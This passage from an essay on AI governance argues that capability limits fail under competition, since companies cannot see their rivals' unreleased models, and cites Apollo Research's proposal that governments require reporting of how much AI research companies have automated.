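Even a perfect measure wouldn't solve the problem of competition. OpenAI praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but an agreed limit works only if competitors stop competing at that point. The fishers of Alanya could keep their agreement because each could see who was in his spot, whereas an AI company can't see how capable its rivals' unreleased models are. Apollo Research wants governments to require companies to report how much of their AI research they have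 automated, which would give officials some idea of who was about to pull ahead. Companies in other countries would have to report too, or a limit would mainly hold back the companies that obeyed it.
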